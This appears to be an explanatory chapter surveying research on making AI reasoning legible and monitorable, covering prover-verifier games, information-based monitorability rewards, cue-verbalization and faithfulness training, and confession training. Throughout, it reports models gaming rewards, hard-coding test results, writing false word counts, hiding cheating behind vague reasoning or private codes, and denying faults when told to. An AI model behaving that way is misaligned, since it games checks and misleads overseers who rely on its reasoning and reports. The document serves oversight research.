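The helpful prover gains by being clear, and the sneaky prover gains by hiding its mistakes well.

#### The equilibrium theorem

Kirchner and colleagues analyze a game in which the verifier commits to a scoring rule and the provers then choose their best responses. They prove that every equilibrium of this game has completeness (the helpful prover's solutions are always right and get a score of 1) and soundness (every wrong solution gets a score of 0). They also prove that any verifier and helpful prover with these properties form an equilibrium with a suitable sneaky prover.

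To see why, suppose the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above 0. The sneaky prover earns more from this solution than from a wrong one that scores 0, so it will choose the higher-scoring one, and the verifier's loss will rise above 0. A perfect verifier would have no loss, so the flawed one can't be the best choice. Similarly, a helpful prover that gets a problem wrong can always earn more by switching to a right answer.

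This argument assumes that the provers can write any solution to any problem. The sneaky prover therefore finds every flaw, and the helpful prover can solve everything. Real models can do neither. The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

The last assumption limits what the theorem implies about showing work. "Right" refers only to the final answer, so a verifier that can solve the pencil problem by itself can give a score of 1 to "6" with no steps shown, and the theorem's conditions still hold. The prover needs to write out the steps only if the verifier is too weak to judge the answer without them.

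### Five rounds of training

Kirchner and colleagues gave the verifier about a thousandth of the prover's training computation in their main experiment. They split the problems in half so that the verifier and the prover never trained on the same ones. In each round they trained the verifier first and then the prover, starting both from their original weights. Only the collection of solutions carried over between rounds. Each new verifier trained on the original prover's solutions and those from every previous round, including sneaky ones that had fooled earlier verifiers.

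In practice, the verifier learned by comparing a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. If V is its unrestricted score, the main part of the loss is

−log σ(V(right) − V(wrong))

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the right solution leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. A small additional penalty keeps the scores close to zero.

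The most successful prover reward violated the first of the theorem's two conditions. A solution with a below-average verifier score earned −1, even if it fit the prover's role. If the score was above average, the solution earned the difference when it fit the role and lost the difference when it didn't. A helpful prover could therefore lose more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for an incorrect one that scored slightly above average.

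Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward similar to the one in the table above, which roughly meets both conditions, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles settled into different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. Late in that training, a very small classifier could still easily distinguish the styles, whereas under the more successful reward it did little better than chance by the last round.

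#### How the flaws changed

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in round 3 is all correct, but the solution uses the wrong number from the problem to work out Shawna's age.

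The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with new provers trained only to deceive, using three different rewards. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Verifiers with a thousandth of the computation remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round. This robustness is weaker than the soundness in the theorem, which covers every possible wrong solution.

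With a verifier ten times smaller than the main one, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with meaningless phrases. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. Another reason may be that a stronger verifier depends less on readable steps.

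### What people could check in 45 seconds

The researchers also tested whether people found the solutions easier to check. They asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. The researchers dropped four people whose results were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

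For comparison, OpenAI also trained a prover only on whether its final answer was right. This prover became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from the highly trained prover as from less trained ones, and took longer to judge them correctly. Their performance declined most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

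The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original model.

The study left out problems where a prover's sampled answers were all right or all wrong. As a prover improves, this can leave a harder set of problems, which may explain some of the decline under correctness-only training. It can't easily explain the whole decline, because the helpful prover also improved without its solutions becoming harder to judge.

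The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to detect is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy. The main study had a short time limit, so it tested quick checking, and a careful reader with ten minutes might rank the solutions differently.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap called the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half of the accuracy gain from correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover's solutions were less accurate but more readable,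 so the size of the tax depends partly on which versions one compares.

Other experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on how a developer combines the goals. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three listener models the first part of a model's reasoning and rewarded the model when the listeners continued it to the same answer the model had reached. Training on this reward alone lowered Qwen3-14B's average accuracy across four test sets by 3.2 percentage points. Adding a reward for right answers still left the model below its starting accuracy. When the researchers instead trained it first on the listener reward and then on the text of correct answers, its accuracy rose by 1.8 points, about one point less than with correctness training alone.

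Yu and colleagues trained small models on puzzles, with extra rewards for reasoning that the model used and that a second model could follow. The rewards improved both properties without lowering accuracy. Training a model to reason legibly therefore doesn't have to make it less accurate, at least for small models on puzzles.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models partial reasoning from 12 existing open models, using about 84,000 chains of thought, and measured how often the weak models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to help them slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. The 12 models differ in size, training data and style, so the correlation doesn't show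 that training for accuracy caused the difference.

### A fixed solver and a translator

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models, much as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's reasoning for the verifier. A sneaky translator, which also sees the right answer, writes convincing solutions that end in a wrong answer.

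The translator's reward has the same two conditions as before, except that its role is now to keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong. Kim and Lee prove that at equilibrium the translator always keeps the answer, and the verifier scores every translation with a right answer 1 and every solution with a wrong answer 0. They also prove that these properties are enough for an equilibrium. The theorem is more realistic than the earlier one because it no longer requires the prover to solve every problem, but it still requires a verifier that can become perfect and a sneaky translator that can find any flaw.

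In the theorem, the translator is rewarded more for a convincing translation even when the solver is wrong, so it has an incentive to disguise the solver's mistakes. This does no harm at equilibrium, because the verifier rejects every wrong answer, but a real verifier will miss some. In the experiments, Kim and Lee penalized translations of wrong answers more the further they scored above the average. The change is sensible, but the reward no longer meets the theorem's conditions.

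They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, with grade-school problems again. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. This was easy, because the prompt contained that answer and told the translator to end with it. The 22.3% for the ordinary game is a questionable baseline, because Kim and Lee changed several details of Kirchner and colleagues' method and stopped the game at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. Their own method ran for eight rounds. They also suggest that the ordinary prover might have done better if it could reason privately before writing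 its proof.

Whether the translations are easier to check remains untested. Kim and Lee ran no human study and rely on sample outputs, which became shorter and more structured. In one sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The round 8 translator gave yesterday's number as 42, today's as 3 × 42 = 126, and the answer as 168, leaving out the final addition, 42 + 126. The sneaky translator wrote essentially the same two steps but answered 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right, so in this case the shorter solution gives the checker more work.

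### A sound argument that the solver never used

In all of these games, the verifier judges whether an answer is right, and the prover's reward depends on that judgment. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of legibility ignores how the prover reasoned. A legible solution, like a formal proof, is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, but not for an overseer who wants to know how the model got it.

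In the leaked-key case, a translator would probably earn a higher reward for presenting a valid derivation than for reporting that the solver copied the answer. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but their reward compares only the final answers. They call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, whether or not it reports how the solver got it.

The same problem can arise without any cheating. A solver may try three methods, make two mistakes and find the answer on the fourth attempt. A weak verifier would find a tidy derivation easier to check than an accurate record of this search, so the solver earns more reward for the tidy version. If the verifier needs to see steps, hiding the work is no longer a good strategy, but showing the real work is the best one only if it is also the most convincing.

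A separate translator helps an overseer because the solver's own chain of thought doesn't have to convince the verifier, so the developer can keep it and read it alongside the translation. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the chain of thought directly could limit performance and encourage a model to hide its intentions. But the solver is still rewarded only for its final answers, so it has no incentive to keep its chain of thought readable or faithful.

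The training doesn't even guarantee that the steps are sound. In both experiments, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if its steps were faulty. The verifier's loss therefore rewards it for accepting such solutions, and the helpful prover isn't penalized for writing them if the verifier accepts them. These solutions would matter most for yes-or-no questions, where faulty reasoning often leads to the right answer.

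The training also needs known answers to label the verifier's examples and to decide whether each solution fits its role. A developer with an answer key can already tell which solutions are right, so the games would be most useful on problems without one. It therefore matters whether legible writing and a reliable verifier carry over to such problems. Neither Kirchner and colleagues, who trained on a single set of problems, nor Kim and Lee tested this. Prover-estimator debate doesn't need an answer key because it asks people to judge only the smallest claims, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not yet shown that models can learn to play it.

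## Rewarding reasoning that tells a reader what the model will do

The prover-verifier games reward reasoning that makes a right answer convincing. A developer worried about misconduct instead needs to be able to tell from the reasoning what the model is about to do. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. Their reward needs no answer key or labels of good or bad behavior.

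### How much a reader can gain

In their setup, a model is given a prompt X, writes a chain of thought Z, and then produces an output O based on both. A monitor reads X and Z and guesses Y, a property of the output, such as whether it is code that cheats on its tests.

*Conditional mutual information*, written I(Y; Z | X), measures how much the reasoning Z reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows the prompt X. Suppose Y is whether a model cheats on a problem, and it cheats on half its attempts. If the reasoning always reveals whether it will cheat, the information is one bit. If the reasoning always leaves the reader either 90% sure that it will cheat or 90% sure that it won't, the information is about 0.53 bits. If the reasoning doesn't help, the information is zero.

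Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal reader gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

with information measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). An ideal reader guesses the most probable value of Y, so the gain can't exceed the amount by which the reasoning shifts the probabilities. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that shift in terms of the information. In the 90% example, the bound allows a gain of 86 percentage points, while the actual gain is 40. The proof counts each shift twice, once where probability rises and once where it falls, so a more careful version would halve the bound to 43 points.

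The information that reasoning carries about the whole output has two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part concerns the property the monitor is looking for, and the second concerns everything else about the output. Neither can be negative, so reasoning that contains no information about the output can't help the monitor. But reasoning can contain a lot of information about the output and still be useless to the monitor, because all of that information may be in the second part. For example, the reasoning might reveal whether the code will use a "for" loop or a "while" loop, but not whether the code will cheat. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, even on tasks the model can't do without written steps.

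This measure also misses some reasoning that the model uses. If a model always writes out the three steps of the pencil problem and always answers 6, the prompt alone determines the answer. The reasoning then adds no information about the answer, however much the model relies on it.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal reader for two reasons. One is an *information gap*, where the monitor misjudges which output will follow from the reasoning, as might happen if the model reasons in private shorthand. The other is *elicitation error*, where the monitor could foresee the output but misjudges whether it counts as cheating. A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models are poor at hiding messages in text and plausible excuses often distract monitors.

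### The reward, step by step

The model makes several attempts at the same prompt (16 in the main experiments). For attempt i, with reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ, the developer calculates how likely the model is to produce oᵢ after its own reasoning, and how likely it is on average after each of the reasonings in the group. The information estimate is

log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [average over k of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

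The developer divides this by the length of the output, multiplies it by a constant a, caps the result at b, and adds it to the task reward.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding problem, and one of them cheats by hard-coding the expected test results. Its output is 20 tokens long, a is 20 and b is 0.5. With made-up likelihoods, the cheating attempt earns:

| Reasoning before the cheat | Likelihood after own reasoning | After the other three | Average | Log ratio | Added reward |
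|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits hard-coding | 0.80 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| Vague | 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Describes a general method | 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Dividing by 20 tokens and multiplying by 20 leaves the log ratio unchanged here, and the cap reduces 1.16 to 0.50.

Anwar and colleagues mainly tested this reward in a difficult situation, where the developer also rewards the model for reasoning that a monitor doesn't flag. In their coding experiment, passing the visible tests earns 1, and the monitor adds 1 if it sees no cheating and subtracts 1 if it does. If the monitor flags only open admissions, the totals in the example are:

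| Strategy | Tests | Monitor | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution, clearly explained | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Cheat after describing a general method | 1 | 1 | −0.69 | 1.31 |
| Cheat after vague reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Cheat and admit it | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Without the information reward, a real solution and a disguised cheat would both earn 2. The information reward makes the real solution earn more than the disguised cheat, but admitting a cheat still earns the least. If the model can't solve the problem, cheating and hiding it behind vague reasoning earns more than failing honestly. The information reward should therefore work mostly by making cheating less attractive, and only where the model has a better option.

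### Coding and mathematics

In the coding experiment, Qwen2.5-7B received a short Python problem and two of its three tests. Code that passed both visible tests earned the task reward, and the hidden test identified code that worked only on those two. The researchers first trained the model briefly on cheating code so that it would try both cheating and solving the problem properly. In the mathematics experiment, the task reward counted any negative number as correct, and the prompt hinted at this. The monitor was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B.

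For comparison, Anwar and colleagues also tried an *oracle* reward, which adds 1 if the monitor's verdict is correct and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. This requires knowing which attempts cheated. The results at the end of training, averaged over three runs, were:

| Reward | Cheating, coding | Monitor accuracy, coding | Cheating, math | Monitor accuracy, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 31.9% |
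| Task and monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 96.9% | 6.4% |
| Task, monitor and information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 94.3% |
| Task, monitor and oracle | 5.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 94.4% |

The information reward prevented most of the cheating without any labels, but the model genuinely solved fewer problems than it did under the oracle reward. It solved 71.2% of the coding problems, compared with 79.3%, and 19.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 25.6%.

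When a model rarely cheats, a monitor can be accurate without detecting any cheating. If the model cheats on 1.3% of problems, a monitor that never flags cheating is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the monitor in the table. On coding, it would be right 88.1% of the time, almost the same as the real monitor. The table therefore shows that the model mostly stopped cheating, but not that its reasoning would expose the cheating that remained.

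The mathematics results also show that reasoning can become misleading when no one rewards or penalizes it. When trained on the task reward alone, the model learned to write what looked like a real derivation and then give a negative number. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also identifies flawed task rewards as a cause of reasoning that monitors can't use.

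The information reward worked less well for translating mathematical statements into Lean. The task reward checked only that the translation compiled, so a model could cheat by replacing a theorem with a trivial statement. Cheating fell from 98.4% with the task and monitor rewards to 25.8% with the information reward, compared with 6.3% with the oracle reward. The monitor was right only 51.2% of the time, below the roughly 74% it would have scored by never raising an alarm.

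### Copied answers, private codes and missing motives

The simplest way for a model to make its output predictable is to write it in the reasoning first. If the model's outputs vary between attempts, this earns a high reward, but a monitor learns nothing from the reasoning that it couldn't learn from the output. Anwar and colleagues report that they did not see models exploit the reward this way, and suggest several reasons. Language models tend to reason step by step, and the output isn't settled when the reasoning begins. Copying also earns nothing if every attempt gives the same answer, because that answer is then just as likely after the reasoning from other attempts.

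The argument that the output isn't settled yet is weak, because a model can settle on its output partway through its reasoning. This seems to have happened in the Lean experiment, where 53% of the chains of thought contained the complete output, compared with none after training on the true reward. Anwar and colleagues interpret these copies as drafts, since the model corrected itself in about 5% of attempts, compared with 0.5% after training on the true reward. Deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in each of the three experiments, so copying doesn't explain the main results.

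Anwar and colleagues also trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions with a prompt stating that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. With this prompt, 55% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. Open attempts to game the reward stayed at about 1%. They see no meaningful difference in the information estimate, but it rose by 0.013, from 0.051 to 0.064. That is slightly more than the 0.012 difference between training with the information reward (0.051) and training on the task reward (0.039). Models that understand the reward may therefore exploit it more.

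Another risk is that the model learns a private code. The reward uses the model's own likelihoods, so shorthand that only the model can read earns as much as plain English. To test this, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while making a monitor expect it to fail. In one of five runs with the information reward added, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it partly fooled the monitor by leaving out steps or writing mistakes that the model then ignored. In the fifth, it wrote text that the monitor could not follow. That run had by far the highest information estimate, although the model then failed to solve the equations. Using the monitor's likelihoods instead could remove the incentive for private codes, but the researchers have not tried this.

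The reward also gives the model no incentive to reveal a motive that leaves no trace in the output. In the leaked-key case, suppose all four attempts answer 6. Both "I copied 6 from the answer key" and an invented derivation make 6 almost certain, but so does the reasoning in the other attempts. The log ratio is therefore about zero for both, and the model earns no more for disclosing the copying than for inventing a derivation. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when a monitor is looking for a property of the reasoning process or of the model itself. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, add that the reward can favor information unrelated to what the monitor is looking for.

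### Repairing reasoning after training

In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use the information reward in a separate stage after other training. They focus it on the least informative reasoning and penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. The penalty discourages the model from giving existing words new, private meanings.

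They started with a coding model that had learned to hide its cheating:

| Training | Cheating | Real solutions | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

This table gives the detection rate that the earlier results lacked. The reasoning became more revealing, but with the penalty the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less.

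The researchers distinguish *revelation*, where the model's behavior stays the same but its reasoning now discloses it, from *replacement*, where both the reasoning and the behavior change. The reward favors neither. Which one training produces depends on what the model tends to do before training and what it can easily learn.

The method also partly repaired reasoning that a length penalty had damaged. On science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost quality, which another model rated for completeness and readability, while keeping 80% of the token savings.

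### Teaching a model to admit shortcuts first

A developer can also change the model's habits before reinforcement learning starts. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. During reinforcement learning, 90% of the questions contained a cue, and the model was rewarded for following it. The reward depended only on the final letter, so admitting the cue's influence earned as much as inventing a reason.

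One version of the model first learned from reasoning that Claude 4 Sonnet had edited to admit the influence of a cue, a method called *verbalization fine-tuning*. Another learned to ignore cues, and a third had no preparation. The researchers used two cues for the preparation and tested the models on five others:

| Preparation | Admits the cue before reinforcement learning | Admits it afterwards | Undetected cheating afterwards |
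|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| None | 8% | About 11% | 88% |
| Learned to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |

By the end, all three versions followed the cues at least 99% of the time. Learning to ignore cues gave no lasting protection because the reward directly favored following them. Admitting the cues' influence was compatible with the reward, so this habit could survive.

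The habit also became much stronger, which a simple tie doesn't explain. The rates that Turpin and colleagues report suggest a reason. Before reinforcement learning, the prepared model followed cues in roughly 10% of its responses and admitted it in 43% of those. It also wrongly said it had followed a cue in about 3% of its other responses. So about 60% of the responses that mentioned following a cue had followed one, compared with 6% of the rest. Responses with an admission therefore earned the reward far more often, and training reinforced admitting. Once the model followed every cue, admitting it no longer gave an advantage, but the habit remained, like the leftover text in the loan example. In the unprepared model, fewer than 1% of responses admitted following a cue, so training had very little honest reasoning to reinforce.

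Later in training, the prepared model attributed its answer to the cue almost every time, and these admissions became less informative because they often left out what it would otherwise have answered. In a separate run, the researchers left three cues out of reinforcement learning as well. On these, the rate of undetected cheating was 15% for the prepared model and 63% for the unprepared one. The cues were simple enough to follow without reasoning, and Turpin and colleagues warn that teaching a model to discuss exploits could help it find more complicated ones.

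### Testing explanations on changed questions

To directly reward a model for admitting that a cue influenced its answer, a developer can check what the model answers without the cue. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ran a model on each question with and without a cue. A second model read the question with the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counted as faithful if the prediction was right.

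Suppose a cue changes a model's answer from A to B. If the reasoning defends B on its merits, the simulator will probably predict B for the version without the cue and be wrong. If the reasoning shows that the facts favor A and that the model chose B to defer to the user, the simulator can correctly predict A. Honest reasoning therefore gets a higher reward than an invented defense. When the cue makes no difference, reasoning that falsely attributes the answer to it misleads the simulator and gets a lower reward.

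In one example, a user asked whether eating a husband's last donut was morally unacceptable and suggested that it wasn't. After training, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that it was unacceptable, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's opinion. On a set of logic questions, a monitor caught 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

Hase and Potts got most of this improvement by having the model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning and then training it on the rewrites. This method took about two hours to reach a score that took more than ten hours with reinforcement learning alone, and it worked better on new cues. Rewriting helps when the model produces honest reasoning too rarely for reinforcement learning to reinforce it.

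The gains were mostly limited to certain kinds of questions and cues. When the changed questions were more general, such as the same question about a different mineral, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 percentage points. Training raised a combined score for catching influence and avoiding false alarms from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

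The test can also reward the wrong report, because it rewards reporting what would have changed the answer, which isn't always what produced it. If a model copies a leaked 6 but could easily have solved the pencil problem, it will answer 6 with or without the key. If admitting that it copied makes the simulator expect a different answer, the admission earns less than an invented derivation.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use a simpler reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question. The model gets 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed its decision or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. If insertions change half the decisions, always mentioning them and never mentioning them both average 0.5. If they change only 10%, never mentioning them averages 0.9, so the data need to be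 balanced.

The correlation between an insertion's influence on the model's decision and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a dataset not used in training. When a model was trained only to predict which insertions would change its decisions, its predictions correlated with influence about as strongly, but its explanations still seldom mentioned those insertions. A lack of self-knowledge therefore does not fully explain the missing disclosure. What the models learned from random words carried over only weakly, or not at all, to user opinions.

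Fu and colleagues show that such tests can also mislead the developer who runs them. Suppose a model gives a cued answer 50% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. The cue may have caused only 60% of the cued answers. If a monitor detects the cue's influence in 60% of all cued answers, it may be catching every answer the cue caused, or as few as a third of them. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on a set of logic questions rose by 12.5 points under the first, optimistic assumption and fell by 6.2 under the second, pessimistic one.

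Training a model to score better on one test of faithfulness doesn't necessarily improve its scores on others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on tests that damage the reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and check how the answer changes. Training on one of these tests improved scores on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Training on a different kind of test, which removes the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights, improved scores on the other tests more consistently, in 24 of 30 comparisons on the first dataset and 23 of 25 on the second.

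## Rewarding a separate honest report

The methods in the previous section reward a model for the reasoning it writes before answering, or for how it explains its answer. OpenAI has tried rewarding a separate report, which it calls a confession, without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning. After the model answers, OpenAI uses a system message (an instruction from the developer, not the user) to ask the model to report whether its answer did what it should have.

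OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a confession as a report in which the model lists every instruction and objective, stated or implied, that its answer should have met. The model also says whether the answer met each one and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness, and this score has no effect on the answer's reward.

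### Why the two rewards have to be separate

Suppose a model has cheated on a coding task and its answer has earned a reward of 1. It can earn up to 1 more for its confession. With made-up figures, the judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time:

| Confession | Separate rewards | Admitting forfeits the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the cheating | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
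| Denies the cheating | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

When the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, admitting the cheating is the model's better strategy. If the model loses the answer's reward by admitting it, denial is better unless the developer rewards the confession more than 2.5 times as much as the answer.

The confession's reward must not reinforce the answer either. If it did, a model could earn reward by making blatant mistakes that are easy to report, much as a model rewarded only by the Brier score can earn reward by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions on 25% of samples and did not train the model on the task in those samples. The separation is incomplete because the same weights produce the answer and the confession.

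In the leaked-key case, a model can keep its reward for answering 6 and earn a second one for reporting "I copied 6 from the answer key", as long as the judge counts copying as a fault. Under most of the schemes in earlier sections, the model earned less for that sentence than for an invented derivation. But the confession doesn't replace the chain of thought, which may still contain the invented derivation.

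### The path of least resistance

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that learns to fool the judge of its answers usually won't learn to fool the judge of its confessions, because honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

In their example, a model has a 10% chance of passing a hard coding task honestly and a 50% chance of passing it with a hack, so hacking earns more on average. Suppose the confession judge is just as easy to fool and accepts a false denial half the time. Admitting the hack then earns more than denying it if the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time. The judge can therefore have serious flaws and still make honest confession the better strategy, as long as it accepts honest admissions more often than false denials.

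They expect this for two reasons. A model that cheated can usually show how it did so, for example by pointing to the line of code that detects the test. The judge then has to check only that claim, which is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. Both reasons are weaker for subtle faults than for blatant, deliberate cheating, because the evidence is harder to present and a denial is harder to refute.

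### What the trained model admitted

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, with relatively little computation, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. One task was to write a program that ran in essentially no time, which was impossible. Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

That figure is a share of all responses, so the share of misbehavior that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half its responses, it would have left about 9% of the misbehavior unreported, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth, the unreported share would be 44%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, measures this more directly, reporting that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehavior in 11 of 12 evaluations.

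The same summary breaks down the results of five tests for hallucination, meaning invented facts:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures don't account for almost 5% of responses, so any rates based on them are approximate. The model appears to have admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but also to have confessed to hallucinating after about 21% of its sound answers. An overseer would catch most of the hallucinations but also get a fair number of false alarms.

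It is less clear that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its mistaken confessions from that stage. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version more often reported failing an objective as a result, while the untrained version more often reported being unsure. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. Greater thoroughness could explain these results just as well as greater honesty.

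The model probably learned more than just what its training judge rewarded, because that judge scored the general accuracy of a confession, whereas the judge in the evaluations checked for a particular kind of misconduct. However, the training judge tended to give higher scores to longer confessions, and a longer confession has more chances to mention the right fault.

### A judge that couldn't count

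One experiment tested the path-of-least-resistance argument more directly by using a weak judge for both answers and confessions. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. In one letter it wrote, the first sentence ended with "(12)", although the published English version has 11 words.

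As the model learned this trick, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the word limits. But the model's confessions became more reliable, and by the end it admitted to breaking the limits in nearly 100% of the cases where it had done so. In its confession about the chef's letter, it said that it had described the new sport as asked but had not met the word counts.

A judge that believed every admission could produce the same trend, since the model would then gain by always admitting failure. Barak and colleagues report that confessions were also accurate when the model had met the limits, which makes this explanation less likely. The experiment did not include a comparison run with the same answer rewards but without confession training, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the confession reward and how much from the model getting better at recognizing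 a trick it used so often.

A small independent replication used the open model Qwen3-8B on a similar task. Confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, while the model continued to add false word counts in more than 80% of its answers. But a program scored the confessions by counting the words, so the replication doesn't test whether honesty earns more reward under a weak judge. The model also didn't discover the trick through training, because the prompt asked for the word counts.

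The trained model stayed honest when a system prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against it. When the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures. In separate tests, requiring models without confession training to number every word before confessing removed most of their incorrect confessions, because the models had mostly been failing to check their work rather than hiding what they found.

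### Faults the model doesn't report

OpenAI found the same pattern in GPT-5 Thinking. Almost all the faults it failed to confess were ones it had apparently not recognized, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had made a mistake without noticing. A confession that reports no faults is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, but better evidence that the model didn't knowingly cheat.

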